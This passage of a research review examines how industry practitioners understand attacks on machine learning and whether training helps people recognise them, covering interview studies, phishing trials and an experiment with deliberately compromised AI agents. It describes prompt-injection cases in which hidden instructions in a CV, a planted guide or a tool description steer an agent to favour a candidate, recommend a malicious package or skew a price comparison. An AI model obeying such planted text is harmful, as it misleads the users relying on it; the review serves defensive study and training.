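For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 organisations about how they protected their machine-learning systems. Eighteen had more than 1,000 employees, and 22 worked in security-sensitive fields such as finance, healthcare and government. According to later papers that summarise the interviews, most of the organisations lacked the tools to protect their models, and most of their machine-learning engineers and incident responders lacked the skills, although organisations like these should have been better prepared than most. They worried most about poisoning. Only two of the 28 built their systems from scratch, while ten used ready-made services from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and so relied on those suppliers for part of their defence.

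Kumar and colleagues included no start-ups, a gap that Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022) partly filled in *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* by interviewing 15 people at European companies with fewer than 200 employees. Each participant described one of their projects and drew its pipeline (the steps from collecting data to using the model's output) on a digital whiteboard, adding any threats they could think of. The interviewers then explained some attacks and asked how each might affect the project. They date the interviews to 2019 but also write that the Covid-19 pandemic forced them to interview online, so the real date must be later.

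Five of the 15 participants did not mention attacks on machine learning until the interviewers raised them. Participants also confused these attacks with ordinary security problems. One, thinking aloud about evasion, said that an attacker would have to know "which keys we use", but evasion requires only an input that the model will accept. Another took "backdoor" to mean a malicious Python module (a piece of ready-made code), while the interviewers meant a trigger hidden in a model. Malicious modules are a real danger, and attackers used this method when they tampered with LiteLLM in 2026. But checking modules does not detect a trigger in the training data, so anyone who teaches the term to developers should explain which kind of backdoor they mean.

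Some participants also had defences without knowing it. Eight described measures that make attacks on a model harder, but they had often adopted these measures for other reasons. Some had people check the system's output, and others retrained the model on examples where its confidence was low, which improved its accuracy. A team that doesn't realise a check also protects the model might drop it to save money.

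Researchers usually study an attack on one model in isolation, but 11 of the participants presented their project as a series of steps, and six described several models or pipelines within it. A course that explains poisoning with one dataset and one classifier would leave these people to work out which of their models the attack could reach.

### Does knowledge go with concern?

In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 people anonymously online. They first asked each person to name the most pressing security challenge in their work with AI, without mentioning any attack. Only 21 of the remarks they sorted were about attacks on machine learning, compared with 35 about ordinary security, such as access control, and 52 about data, such as leaks of sensitive records.

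Participants then rated the relevance of five real attacks and one that the researchers had invented, in which a pattern in the training data deletes the model after training. The 40 people who said they knew about AML rated the real attacks, but not the invented one, as more relevant than the other 99 did. This suggests that they had some actual knowledge and were not simply more worried about everything. These 40 also reported more safeguards, such as documentation, fail-safe plans and incident response.

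Teaching people about AML may lead them to protect their systems, but Grosse and colleagues point out that the influence could run the other way, because people who are already worried go looking for information. Working for a company that takes security seriously could also explain both why people know about AML and why they protect their systems.

Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, report a related link between a background in cybersecurity and concern about AI attacks, but their data do not support it. They gave a ten-minute questionnaire to 12 professionals in security or machine learning, recruiting some of them at a conference in March 2023. In a separate study, they tested a training game on students.

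The first problem is the question used to measure concern. Kakkad and colleagues write that they used question 13, but in their appendix this question asks whether machine learning "is essential in today's computer ecosystem". The answers they tabulate range from "extremely relevant" to "not relevant", which matches question 10, on how relevant security is to machine learning. They probably used the answers to question 10 and gave the wrong number. Even so, someone can think security is highly relevant to machine learning without being worried about it.

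Their answers for security education look like this:

| | Extremely relevant | Moderately relevant | Relevant, but no interdependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security education (7 people) | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| No security education (5 people) | 3 | 1 | 1 |

If these answers did measure concern, the people with a security education would seem less concerned. Only one of the seven chose the strongest answer, compared with three of the five who had no security education.

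The second problem is the arithmetic. Kakkad and colleagues used Fisher's exact test, which suits very small samples. It considers every table T with the same row and column totals and works out the probability P(T) of each one if education and answers were unrelated. The p-value is the total probability of all the tables that are no more likely than the observed one:

p = Σ P(T), for every T with P(T) ≤ P(T<sub>observed</sub>)

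There are 792 ways to choose which seven of the 12 people have a security education, and 28 of them produce the table above, so its probability is 28/792, or 0.035. Kakkad and colleagues used this as the p-value and reported a correlation because it was below the usual threshold of 0.05. But they should also have counted the three other tables that are no more likely than this one, which account for another 29 of the 792 ways. The correct p-value is 57/792, or about 0.07. With the same correction, the other two correlations they report are no longer significant either.

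| Background | Figure reported | Correct p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Years of experience in security | 0.017 | 0.80 |
| Education in security | 0.035 | 0.07 |
| Education in privacy | 0.001 | 0.73 |

The privacy education result also contains an error, since the formula printed in the appendix gives a p-value of 0.18, not 0.001. Even a correct p-value just below 0.05 would be weak evidence, because Kakkad and colleagues list six comparisons on the same 12 people, and six independent tests at that threshold can have about a one in four chance of producing at least one false positive.

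The claim may still be true. In the 2022 survey, the 15 participants from IT security companies were significantly more concerned than the rest about backdoors, evasion and membership inference. However, the views of the four people from cybersecurity companies in the start-up interviews differed widely. One designed the company's system with known attacks in mind, while another couldn't imagine how evasion would work in real life.

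Boenisch, Battis and colleagues looked for other influences in a 2021 survey, *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems*. Grosse and colleagues report that it had 83 participants and Kakkad and colleagues report 72, but both say awareness was low. Grosse and colleagues add that people who developed models scored higher than people who only applied them. Their own survey did not confirm this, but the two surveys are hard to compare because the 2021 score also covered privacy and ordinary security.

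### Training, responsibility and time

Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, tried to find out why developers do so little about attacks. They interviewed 21 people, mostly data scientists and data engineers, hired through the freelancing platform Upwork. They didn't mention security when hiring, which was a good precaution because doing so would have attracted people interested in the subject. Nearly half of the participants did not know of adversarial machine learning, and only one had put a defence in place. Some confused it with generative adversarial networks, a largely unrelated way of training models that shares the word "adversarial".

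Participants mostly learned what their projects, employers or degrees required, which almost never included AML. Company security courses taught them about passwords and phishing. Only one person, who worked for a defence contractor, recalled being assigned work on AML, and even that person's team often had to persuade clients that the attacks were real.

University courses did a little better. The three participants who had encountered AML in one could each name at least one threat to a real system, but none could describe a concrete defence of the data or the model. These courses therefore taught only half of what a developer needs under the definition of adversarial literacy used here.

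People who wanted to learn on their own could use research papers, which they found hard to follow and harder to apply, or podcasts and blog posts, which had little detail. The defence contractor estimated that one practitioner in ten could read the papers. Several participants had come across AML only by chance, through a podcast or social media. Mink and colleagues knew of no AML course on the large online platforms at the time, though this may have changed since.

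Unclear responsibility was another obstacle. Mink and colleagues found that companies had not made clear who should defend the models, and that machine-learning and security teams rarely talked to each other. In the start-up interviews, 4 of the 15 participants placed the responsibility elsewhere. One expected the weak point to be the client, and another called machine-learning security a concern for "the other teams". Either answer could be correct in a particular company, but if the other teams also think the responsibility lies elsewhere, nobody will look for poisoned data.

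Security also competes with work that people notice sooner. One of Mink's participants had no time to read the research, and others described having to keep up with a constant stream of new models and methods. About two thirds of the professionals in Kakkad's survey expected security measures to affect a model's accuracy, and adversarial training, at least, does. If a manager measures only accuracy, a developer who uses adversarial training would have to accept a worse score, and nobody would record the improvement in security.

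### Were they right not to worry?

These practitioners may have paid little attention to attacks because harmful ones were still rare, a possibility that Bieringer and colleagues accept. Seven of the 15 start-up participants doubted that attackers had the motive or the ability. One who worked in medicine couldn't see what anybody would gain by fooling the company's model. One participant had seen plenty of criminals exploit gaps in AI systems, but the criminals used crude, partly automated fraud rather than the methods in research papers.

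The 2022 survey had similar results. Of the 139 participants, 24 said that somebody had bypassed one of their AI systems or workflows, but only five described an attack on machine learning. Three of the five reported evasion, but two of those three were referring to recognition errors by self-driving vehicles, which they doubted were deliberate. In the clearest case of poisoning, a partner company's data labellers feared that automation would take their jobs, so they stalled or deliberately mislabelled the training data, which required no technical knowledge of adversarial machine learning.

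The best evidence for this view is a larger survey, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023), which asked 271 practitioners which parts of their systems outsiders could access. A quarter said that outsiders had no access to the training data, the model, its inputs or its outputs. The table shows the share of participants whose systems gave outsiders the access that each attack requires.

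| Attack | Access an outsider needs | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion with full knowledge of the model | The model and its inputs | 4.1% |
| Backdoor through training data | The training data and the model's inputs | 4.7% |
| Evasion without access to the model | The model's inputs and outputs | 34.6% |
| Model extraction | The model's inputs and outputs | 35.3% |
| Membership inference | The model's inputs and outputs | 37.3% |

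These shares are probably too low, because about a quarter of participants skipped at least one question on access but still count in the total. Even so, many practitioners who dismissed evasion as irrelevant may have been right about their own systems. Researchers had often assumed conditions that favoured attackers. Of 16 poisoning papers in an earlier review, 13 altered between 10% and 30% of the training data, and few companies in the survey got that much of their data from public sources.

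The same survey's findings on poisoning are less reassuring. About 72% of participants said outsiders could not access their training data, but at least two in five of that group took some of the data from public sources. An attacker could have written some of that public data, even if no outsider can access the company's copy. Almost half of all participants fine-tuned models made by others, which could already contain a backdoor.

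Some attacks may also have gone unnoticed. None of Mink's participants reported monitoring their models for attacks, and almost none had tested their models against an attack before release.

Low concern was therefore defensible for many predictive systems up to 2023, but extending it to agents would be a mistake. Grosse and colleagues left out people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, and the six attacks they studied did not include prompt injection. They asked about third-party access, and a company would probably describe an assistant that reads staff e-mail as internal and closed to outsiders. But anyone who knows an employee's address can send text that the assistant will read. A developer who had good reason to answer "no" in 2023 may need to answer differently for their current project.

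### What people say and what they do

Nearly all these findings depend on what participants said about themselves, and the start-up interviews show that such reports can mislead. One person who reported a high level of AML knowledge seemed to think that poisoning mainly affected neural networks, although it affects other kinds of model too. Another reported no knowledge of security or AML but correctly explained model extraction, saying that someone could send the company 100,000 images, collect the results and build a model from them. Grosse and colleagues relied on similar self-ratings for the link between knowledge and concern.

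The people who answer surveys may also differ from those who don't. Nine people declined to take part after seeing the 2022 questionnaire because they felt they knew too little, had no experience of the topic or thought it irrelevant to their field. The researchers also recruited in an online community for users of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, software for testing models against attacks. Both the refusals and this recruitment would make practitioners look better informed than they are. But up to 35 of the 139 participants may have been academics without industry experience, who would have had little chance to see a real attack.

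*From Preventive to Reactive* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) compares what developers say with what they do, although it concerns ordinary security flaws in AI-written code, not attacks on models. The researchers interviewed 15 software engineers between November 2025 and January 2026, then watched 14 of them complete a programming task with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could build a new feature, set up a new project or fix a bug. The instructions did not mention security, because the researchers wanted to see whether anyone would bring it up.

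In the interviews, most participants rated their trust in AI output between 4 and 7 out of 10, and many named specific security concerns. Yet most of the paper reports that none of the 14 mentioned security in their first prompt, though one passage puts the number who left it out at 12. Only two caught problems that the task had not pointed out. One noticed that the assistant's code for updating a profile took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could edit another user's profile by changing a number. The other fixed the original fault and then asked the assistant whether any security concerns remained, and the assistant identified a way to overload the service.

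These engineers had spent the first part of the session talking about security, so they were unlikely to have forgotten about it. Some may have cared less because the code would never be used. One said he was satisfied with the result for the study but would not be in his actual job. Bappy and colleagues give more weight to how coding assistants work. Developers describe what the program should do, the assistant writes it, and security is left to be checked afterwards if there is time. One participant admitted, "I become lazy with AI tools". Another complained that executives were pushing AI adoption without understanding the risks.

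The participants could probably have passed a quiz on common vulnerabilities, so the gap between their interviews and their performance on the task is a reason for course designers to be wary of written tests. Asking the assistant about remaining problems is a simpler habit to teach, but the evidence for it here comes from one person on one task.

Bappy and colleagues also report that experience did not predict who caught the flaws. They divided participants into those who started work before AI coding tools became common, those who started as the tools were spreading, and those who have always had them. The two people who caught flaws came from the first two groups. But two people out of 14 are too few to show much about whether experience matters. Two people picked at random would have come from the same group about 30% of the time, so even that result would have been weak evidence of an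 effect.

Participants also had only one to five years of experience, so the study contains no information about senior engineers. The grouping is doubtful too, because Bappy and colleagues define the first group as people who began their careers before 2022, but half of its members had only two or three years of experience. The study gives managers reason not to assume that a developer with four or five years' experience will catch such flaws, since most of those in the study missed them, but it doesn't establish that experience makes no difference.

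### Few managers and hardly any risk analysts

Researchers have mostly questioned people who build models or write code. The table shows how many participants had other responsibilities.

| Study | Sample | Managers, auditors and similar roles |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues, 2020 | 28 organisations | Leaders of security and machine-learning teams |
| Bieringer and colleagues, 2022 | 15 people | 8 in managing positions, all at small companies |
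| Grosse and colleagues, 2022 | 139 people | 5 auditors and 3 product owners, among others |
| Mink and colleagues, 2023 | 21 people | 1 data scientist who was also a manager |
| Grosse and colleagues, 2023 | 271 people | Not reported; the survey was for people working directly with models or data |
| Kakkad and colleagues, 2026 | 12 people | None reported |
| Bappy and colleagues, 2026 | 15 people | None |

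A manager at a start-up may well write code too, so we can learn little about managers at a bank from the eight managers in the second row. The five auditors are the closest group to risk analysts, but there are too few of them to analyse separately.

Grosse and colleagues compared technical and non-technical staff in 2022 and found no significant difference in how relevant they thought the attacks were. The paper reports 48 technical and 91 non-technical staff, but these figures are probably swapped, because the engineers, researchers and data scientists alone total about 90. The non-technical group also seems to have combined auditors and product owners with specialists in particular fields, so opposing views within it could easily cancel out.

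This gap matters because managers and clients decide what developers have time to learn. Several of Mink's participants thought that the people who set their requirements knew little about AML and would therefore never ask for it. They may be right, but this is only the data scientists' view. Interviews with the managers might show that they know about the attacks and have decided to spend the money on other risks.

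Risk analysts could also test developers' reasons for dismissing an attack. In the 2022 survey, the most common reason for calling poisoning irrelevant, given 14 times, was that outsiders had no access to the training data. An analyst at one of those companies could ask where each dataset came from, who labelled it, and whether the team had started from someone else's model. The developer would probably know the answers but might never have connected them with security.

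## Experiments on training people to recognise attacks

Few of the developers interviewed had received any training on attacks on AI, so we can't tell from their answers whether training would have helped. Some experiments have tested this more directly, but those on AI are mostly small or measure something other than skill. The largest trials are about phishing, deceptive e-mails that try to get people to click on a link or give away a password.

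### Four methods

Trainers mainly use four methods, each based on a different assumption about why people miss attacks. One is a lesson on what attacks look like and what to do about them, which should help people who don't know the attacks exist.

In a capture-the-flag (CTF) exercise, players attack a practice system to obtain a hidden token, the flag. The idea is that carrying out an attack makes it easier to recognise. Both the HackAPrompt competition and Gandalf, a public game in which players try to get a language model to reveal a password, apply this idea to prompt injection. People can enjoy such games without learning much, and none of the experiments described here tested the games.

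In a simulated attack, an organisation sends its staff a harmless imitation of a real attack during ordinary work. Anyone who falls for it usually sees a page explaining what they missed. Trainers call this embedded training, and hope people will pay more attention just after making a mistake.

A prompt at the moment of risk interrupts someone about to do something dangerous. The rationale is that people often know the rule but aren't thinking about it, like the engineers who discussed security in an interview and then left it out of their instructions to a coding assistant.

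### A three-minute lesson

Aydin (2025), in *Think First, Verify Always*, recruited 151 American adults online and randomly assigned them to one of two short lessons. In the lesson on AI risks, 76 people were told to pause before acting on urgent requests, check important information against another source, consider privacy and fairness, and record what they had checked. The other 75 had a lesson on ordinary security, such as software updates, passwords and backups. Everyone then answered the same 18 questions.

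The group that had the AI lesson got 65.3% of the answers right, compared with 57.4% for the other group. This is a difference of about 1.4 questions. Aydin also reports it as Cohen's d, which compares the difference between the two average scores with how much individual scores vary:

d = (M<sub>lesson</sub> − M<sub>control</sub>) / s

Here M is a group's average score and s is the standard deviation within the groups. The result was 0.52, which researchers usually call a medium effect, and it is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0017). But the table shows that most of the questions had little to do with attacks.

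| What people had to do | Questions | AI lesson | Other lesson | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge news-style statements | 8 | 62.0% | 57.8% | 0.17 |
| Judge claims shown beside a source | 5 | 54.4% | 43.4% | 0.001 |
| Respond to a suspicious e-mail | 3 | 84.7% | 76.0% | 0.064 |
| Resolve an ethical problem | 1 | 52.0% | 36.0% | 0.046 |
| Choose what to record about an incident | 1 | 84.2% | 81.3% | 0.64 |

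Thirteen of the 18 questions tested fact-checking, on topics such as the discovery of water on Pluto and the number of people who watched the last episode of *Friends*. People improved most clearly on claims shown beside a source, where they could find the error by reading carefully. For example, one claim mentioned a list of 50 women in AI ethics, but the list in the source had 100. Checking claims against a source is useful for anyone who relies on a chatbot's answers, but none of the questions involved poisoned data, prompt injection or any other attack on a model.

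The questions about e-mails were the most similar to an attack, but also to the lesson. The lesson told people to verify a sender through a different channel, and the best answer to all three questions was to contact the supposed sender through official channels. Aydin describes the results as evidence that people applied the principles to new situations, but they could have answered these questions just by remembering the advice from a few minutes earlier. Even so, the difference was not statistically significant, perhaps because the other lesson also included some signs of phishing.

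Aydin highlights a 44% improvement in ethical decisions in the conclusion. The figure comes from a single question, on which the share of accepted answers rose from 36% to 52%. The question was about how to deal with employees whom an AI tool had marked as likely to click on phishing e-mails, and the scoring accepted three of the five options.

Nobody tested the participants again later. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier research on ordinary security courses in which gains on quizzes disappeared after four or five months, or in one case after one. A three-minute lesson is short enough to repeat often, but researchers would have to test whether repetition helps.

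### Two capture-the-flag challenges

After surveying professionals, Kakkad and colleagues tested two capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges on 15 students at Carnegie Mellon University. Both were about a bakery whose AI keeps learning from what users type, as Microsoft's Tay did. Students had 15 minutes for each challenge.

In the beginners' challenge, players entered sentences until the model was at least 80% confident about each of six products. Twelve of the 15 students succeeded. In the advanced challenge, players had to sabotage an ordering chatbot by feeding it misleading text until it misidentified a particular cookie, and nobody succeeded.

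Kakkad and colleagues present the two challenges as a demonstration of data poisoning, but only the advanced one required an attack. In the beginners' challenge, the players were improving the model. The students may have learned that user input can change a model, but nobody solved the advanced challenge, so none of them succeeded in poisoning one. Eight of the 15 students still said that 15 minutes was long enough for the advanced challenge, which is a reason not to rely on students' own views of an exercise.

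The before-and-after questions measured attitudes rather than skill. Afterwards, more students rejected the statement that machine learning and security are unrelated, and more thought CTFs were a good way to learn about subjects such as machine learning. Their interest in machine learning did not change, and they were slightly less positive about CTFs as a way to learn security. These results only weakly support the claim in the paper's abstract that the approach "effectively engages interest" in attacks on AI.

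These students were also an unusually willing audience. The posters asked for "security or CTF enthusiasts", ten of the 15 students specialised in information security, and nearly all had played CTFs before. A data scientist sent on the course by a manager may react differently. Kakkad and colleagues could have learned more by asking the students, before and after the exercise, which entries in a small dataset looked poisoned.

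### Working with a compromised agent

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested people in situations much closer to the doctored CV. They built HAT-Lab, a platform where people do realistic tasks with help from an AI agent that the researchers have secretly compromised. They recruited 303 people online and gave each of them three of nine tasks, without saying that the study was about security.

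One task was to choose the best candidate from a set of CVs, one of which contained hidden instructions to the agent. In a programming task, a planted guide led the agent to recommend a malicious software package. In a travel task, the description of a booking tool contained an instruction to add $10 to a competitor's price, so the agent's comparison looked sensible but favoured the wrong company.

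Li and colleagues asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable. They counted "yes" and "unsure" as perceiving the attack. A participant also had to describe how the attack worked to count as identifying it correctly. Each person saw one of three kinds of warning, and the table gives the share who perceived an attack.

| Warning | Everyone | Technical experts | Others |
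|---|---|---|---|
| A single notice at the start | 8.6% | 6.8% | 9.6% |
| A reminder beside every answer | 20.0% | 18.4% | 21.5% |
| A pop-up when the agent's output was suspicious | 25.0% | 22.2% | 26.5% |

With only the notice at the start, 2.7% identified the attack correctly. So about two thirds of those who sensed a problem could not say what it was, and any report from them would have given a security analyst little useful information.

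The study's headline figure of 8.6% is a share of tasks, not of participants as the abstract says, and it covers only the tasks with the weakest warning. The results say 183 people saw that warning, and no whole number of people out of 183 gives 8.6%, but 47 of the 549 tasks they completed does. Over all three warnings, people noticed something in 14.1% of tasks, and 85 of the 303 participants (28%) seem to have noticed something at least once. This is still a poor result, but it is better than the one person in twelve that the abstract implies. The figure of 183 also conflicts with the paper's description of its method, which divides the participants almost equally among the three warnings.

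Every agent in the study was compromised, so the study could not measure a false-alarm rate. Some participants might have answered "unsure" about an agent that was working normally. The missing rate matters for training because a course that makes people suspicious of everything will raise the detection rate but waste a great deal of analysts' time.

Li and colleagues emphasise that technical experts did worse than other people, which they call the "Expert's Paradox". They suggest that experts concentrate on the quality of an agent's work and assume the agent is working honestly. The explanation is plausible, but the gap is small. The percentages imply that experts noticed something in about 12% of their tasks and others in about 15%, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than one time in five. They also report that one set of tasks, including both coding tasks, went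 to people with relevant backgrounds, so the experts may have faced a different mix of attacks.

The gap by education is harder to attribute to chance. People with a master's degree or doctorate noticed something in 4.6% of tasks, compared with 10.7% for everyone else. People who were sure they could spot problems with AI did about as well as people who were not. Managers therefore shouldn't assume that technical or confident staff can do without training.

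Stronger warnings worked better. People noticed something in about three times as many tasks with the pop-up as with the opening notice, which only 24% of people remembered seeing. But the researchers knew when to show the pop-up because they had planted the attacks themselves. A company would need software to detect suspicious output, and its staff would also see pop-ups about harmless output.

The benefit also varied with how easily people could check the agent's work. In the web search task, detection rose from 9.8% with the notice to 50% with the pop-up. In the e-mail task, it rose only from 9.3% to 15%. These figures are rough, since only about 20 people would have done each task with the pop-up if the researchers split participants evenly. Even so, a warning plausibly helps most when there is something simple to check. Some people who missed an attack despite the stronger warnings trusted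 agents more afterwards, because they took the warnings as a sign that the system was protecting them.

Li and colleagues also propose HAT-Lab as a training tool, a "security flight simulator" in which people can make mistakes safely. Minutes after the experience, over 90% of those who had noticed an attack under the two stronger warnings said they would be more cautious in future. The sample questionnaire explains the attack after participants say whether they noticed it, so some of this caution may come from the explanation rather than the simulation. Li and colleagues had no group that did the tasks without an attack, and they did not check whether anyone later behaved differently.

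### Interrupting a real mistake

In *TrainShield*, Pizzenti, Tipaldo and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that teaches users at the moment of risk. If a user opens what looks like a phishing page, or tries to send a credit card number to a chatbot, the extension interrupts with a quiz question and a short explanation, both written by a language model. Eighteen testers used it for about two weeks. On average, they rated its effect on their awareness of risk at 4.2 out of 5, but some couldn't see how the quiz related to the action it interrupted.

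The researchers had no comparison group and did not measure whether the testers made fewer mistakes. But the extension also holds back the sensitive data until the user removes it or confirms that they want to send it, which could prevent some leaks even if users learn nothing from the quiz.

### Phishing training at work

Researchers know much more about phishing training than about training people to recognise attacks on AI systems, because many employers already send simulated phishing e-mails and record who clicks. Ho and colleagues analysed one of the most informative trials, in which UC San Diego Health sent monthly test e-mails to more than 19,500 employees during their normal work over eight months in 2023.

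The organisation assigned employees at random to five groups. In the control group, anyone who clicked on the link saw an ordinary error page. In the other four groups, those who clicked saw a training page, which was either static or interactive, and either generic or adapted to the e-mail they had just fallen for.

The trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group, or about 17 fewer clicks per 1,000 e-mails. Ho and colleagues also estimated the effect with a statistical model that allows for differences between e-mails and between people. It gives the result as an odds ratio:

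OR = [p<sub>T</sub> / (1 − p<sub>T</sub>)] / [p<sub>C</sub> / (1 − p<sub>C</sub>)]

Here p<sub>T</sub> is the chance that a trained person clicks, and p<sub>C</sub> is the chance that an untrained person does. A ratio of 1 would mean that training made no difference. The estimate was 0.905, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.863 to 0.950, so training probably had a real but small benefit. The headline of UC San Diego's own summary, *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*, therefore slightly overstates how ineffective the training was.

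An e-mail's content mattered far more than the training, as these five of the ten e-mails show. The last column is a simple average of the four trained groups.

| Subject of the e-mail | Control group | Trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Problem with a login | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |

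If a company tested its staff with the vacation e-mail in spring and the password e-mail in autumn, clicks would fall by more than 90%, whatever training it had given in between. Without a control group, the company could easily credit the training for the drop. Tests with planted prompt injections would have the same problem, because some injections are much easier to notice than others.

Ho and colleagues give two main reasons why the training achieved so little. First, only employees who clicked saw the training page, about one in ten in a typical month. Many of the rest were still at risk, since 56% of all employees had clicked at least once by the end. Second, most people who reached the page ignored it. Over half of the visits ended within ten seconds, and people completed the training in only 24% of cases. In earlier laboratory studies with much better results, volunteers sometimes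 spent 15 minutes on the material.

People who completed an interactive session later had 19% lower odds of clicking than people who saw the interactive training but never finished it. Those who finished may simply have been more conscientious. Ho and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because people who finished the static training showed no such advantage. However, finishing an interactive exercise takes more effort than scrolling down a page, so it may also select more strongly for conscientious people. A trial in which everyone had to finish could show whether the training itself made the difference.

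Ho and colleagues also found that people who had completed the compulsory annual security course within the past month clicked about as often as those who had taken it more than a year before. This is hard to reconcile with a course that protects people for a while and then wears off. It does not prove that the course is useless, because everybody had to take it and there was no untrained group for comparison.

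### Other phishing trials

Two other studies also found little or no benefit from training. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months. Embedded training did not make them more resistant to phishing, and may have made them more likely to fall for later phishing e-mails. In a smaller follow-up, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), training helped a little, but according to Ho and colleagues, e-mails that only warned of consequences for failing future tests worked just as well. Being reminded about phishing may therefore matter more than what the training teaches.

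In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) studied 12,511 employees of an American financial technology company. One group watched lectures and took a quiz, another did interactive exercises as well, and a third had no training until after the study. Neither kind of training had a statistically significant effect on how often people clicked on a test e-mail or reported it.

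The title overstates the result, because only 462 people were in the untrained group. If about 10% of them clicked, the margin of error on that figure alone would be about 2.7 percentage points either way. The trial could easily have missed a benefit as large as the one in San Diego. It provides stronger evidence that the exercises added little to the lectures, since about 6,000 people had each kind of training.

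In *Does Phishing Training Work?*, an early poster from the project, Rozema and Davis (2025) reported that interactive training raised reporting by 37% compared with the untrained group, based on a sample of about 4,000. The larger study did not confirm the result, which is a reason for caution when a training provider quotes an impressive pilot figure.

Companies that have only their own click records can also misjudge the effect of training. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem with data on 19,341 university employees and 17 test e-mails. People who had clicked on one test e-mail clicked on the next one 20% of the time, compared with 9% for people who had not. People who click tend to differ from those who don't in lasting ways, such as their technical knowledge or job pressures, so this gap doesn't show that the training page made things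 worse.

After adjusting for such differences, Hydari and colleagues estimate that clicking and then seeing the page raised the chance of clicking next time by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. They conclude that most repeat clicking reflects differences between people rather than the effect of having clicked and seen the page. The lower estimate fits this conclusion better, because the upper one would account for about two thirds of the gap.

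They also found that the effect largely disappeared after pages that explained how to report an e-mail, or that used an emotional appeal or a rule of thumb. Pages that marked the warning signs in the e-mail made it slightly worse. But each page went with a particular e-mail, so it is hard to tell whether the page or the e-mail made the difference.

The results on reporting are more encouraging. Lain and colleagues found that employees' reports could reveal new phishing campaigns quickly, and that staff kept reporting over long periods. Rozema and Davis compared when people reported and clicked on each test e-mail in each training group. In 36% to 55% of cases, somebody reported the e-mail before anyone clicked on it, although training did not significantly raise this share. An organisation may gain more from making strange e-mails easy to report, and acting on the first report, than from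 trying to make every employee alert. The same could be true of reporting strange behaviour by an AI agent.

### Would engineers learn more?

None of the trials described here tested whether training engineers on AI attacks helped them handle those attacks better at work. Some of the reasons phishing training failed probably apply to engineers too. Security competes with their other work, as the interviews showed, and an engineer with a deadline can also close a training page quickly. The financial company's employees included technology staff, but an average for the whole workforce is weak evidence about them. The HAT-Lab results give no reason to think technical knowledge is enough.

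But developers have an advantage over employees reading e-mail, who have to judge every message correctly, usually in a few seconds. A developer has to remove the e-mail assistant's forwarding permission only once, and the protection then works even when everyone is tired or busy. Developers also have more time to decide, and colleagues may review their decisions. A course that changed one such decision in ten might be well worth the money, whereas employees who spot one more phishing e-mail in ten will still let most attacks through.

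Security analysts are somewhere in between. Searching logs for a rare attack among thousands of normal events is similar to sorting e-mail, and analysts may lose concentration in the same way. But looking for attacks is their job, so they have more reason to finish the training. The phishing results probably apply most directly to people who use agents without building them, such as the recruiter with the doctored CV. Limits on what the agent can do are likely to help these users more than a course.

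### Ranking the experiments by what they measured

The table orders the studies by what they measured, from the weakest to the strongest evidence that training makes a system safer. A change in attitude is easy to measure but is the weakest evidence. Knowledge is stronger, followed by detecting an attack in a realistic task, and then by behaviour at work. Fewer incidents would be the best evidence.

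| Outcome | Study | Compared trained people with a control group? | Involved an attack on an AI system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude | Kakkad and colleagues | No | Yes |
| Attitude | Pizzenti and colleagues | No | No |
| Knowledge | Aydin | Yes | No |
| Detection | Li and colleagues | No, they compared warnings | Yes |
| Behaviour at work | Ho and colleagues, Lain and colleagues, Rozema and Davis | Yes | No |
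| Fewer incidents | None of these | – | – |

No study has a "yes" in both columns. The nearest thing to evidence on incidents is a study of 7,089 Korean organisations, which Ho and colleagues mention in their review. It found that organisations that spent more time on security training had fewer incidents. But a general concern for security could explain both the extra training and the fewer incidents, just as it could explain the survey's link between knowledge and safeguards.

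The missing trial would randomly assign whole engineering teams, rather than individuals, to different training, because colleagues share what they learn. One group would practise on realistic attacks using the names from a threat taxonomy. A second would do the same exercises without the names, and comparing the two would show whether the names help. A third would spend the same time on ordinary security training and take the AI course after the trial.

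The researchers would then place harmless attacks in the teams' normal work, with management's permission. They might hide an instruction in a document that an agent reads, add mislabelled examples to a dataset, or submit a design in which an agent has a permission it doesn't need. They would record whether anyone noticed each attack, what the teams called it, how they responded, and how often they raised false alarms. They would do this soon after the course and again six months later, using attacks of similar difficulty.

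Such a trial would not have to be enormous. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% level of significance, each group needs roughly this many people:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)] / (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>2</sub>)²

If 10% of untrained people and 20% of trained people noticed an attack, an experiment would need about 200 people in each group to detect the difference. Assigning whole teams to training, rather than individuals, would raise that number somewhat, because members of a team tend to behave alike. Several large companies could run an experiment of this size together.

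Measuring real incidents would be far harder. If 2% of teams suffer a serious attack on an AI system each year and training halves that rate, a one-year trial would need about 2,300 teams in each group, by the same formula. Planted attacks are therefore probably the best measure available to most researchers. A single company could start by giving half its teams the course in spring and the other half in autumn, and planting the same few attacks for all teams between the two courses.

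## Threat modelling and whether lists of threats help people find them

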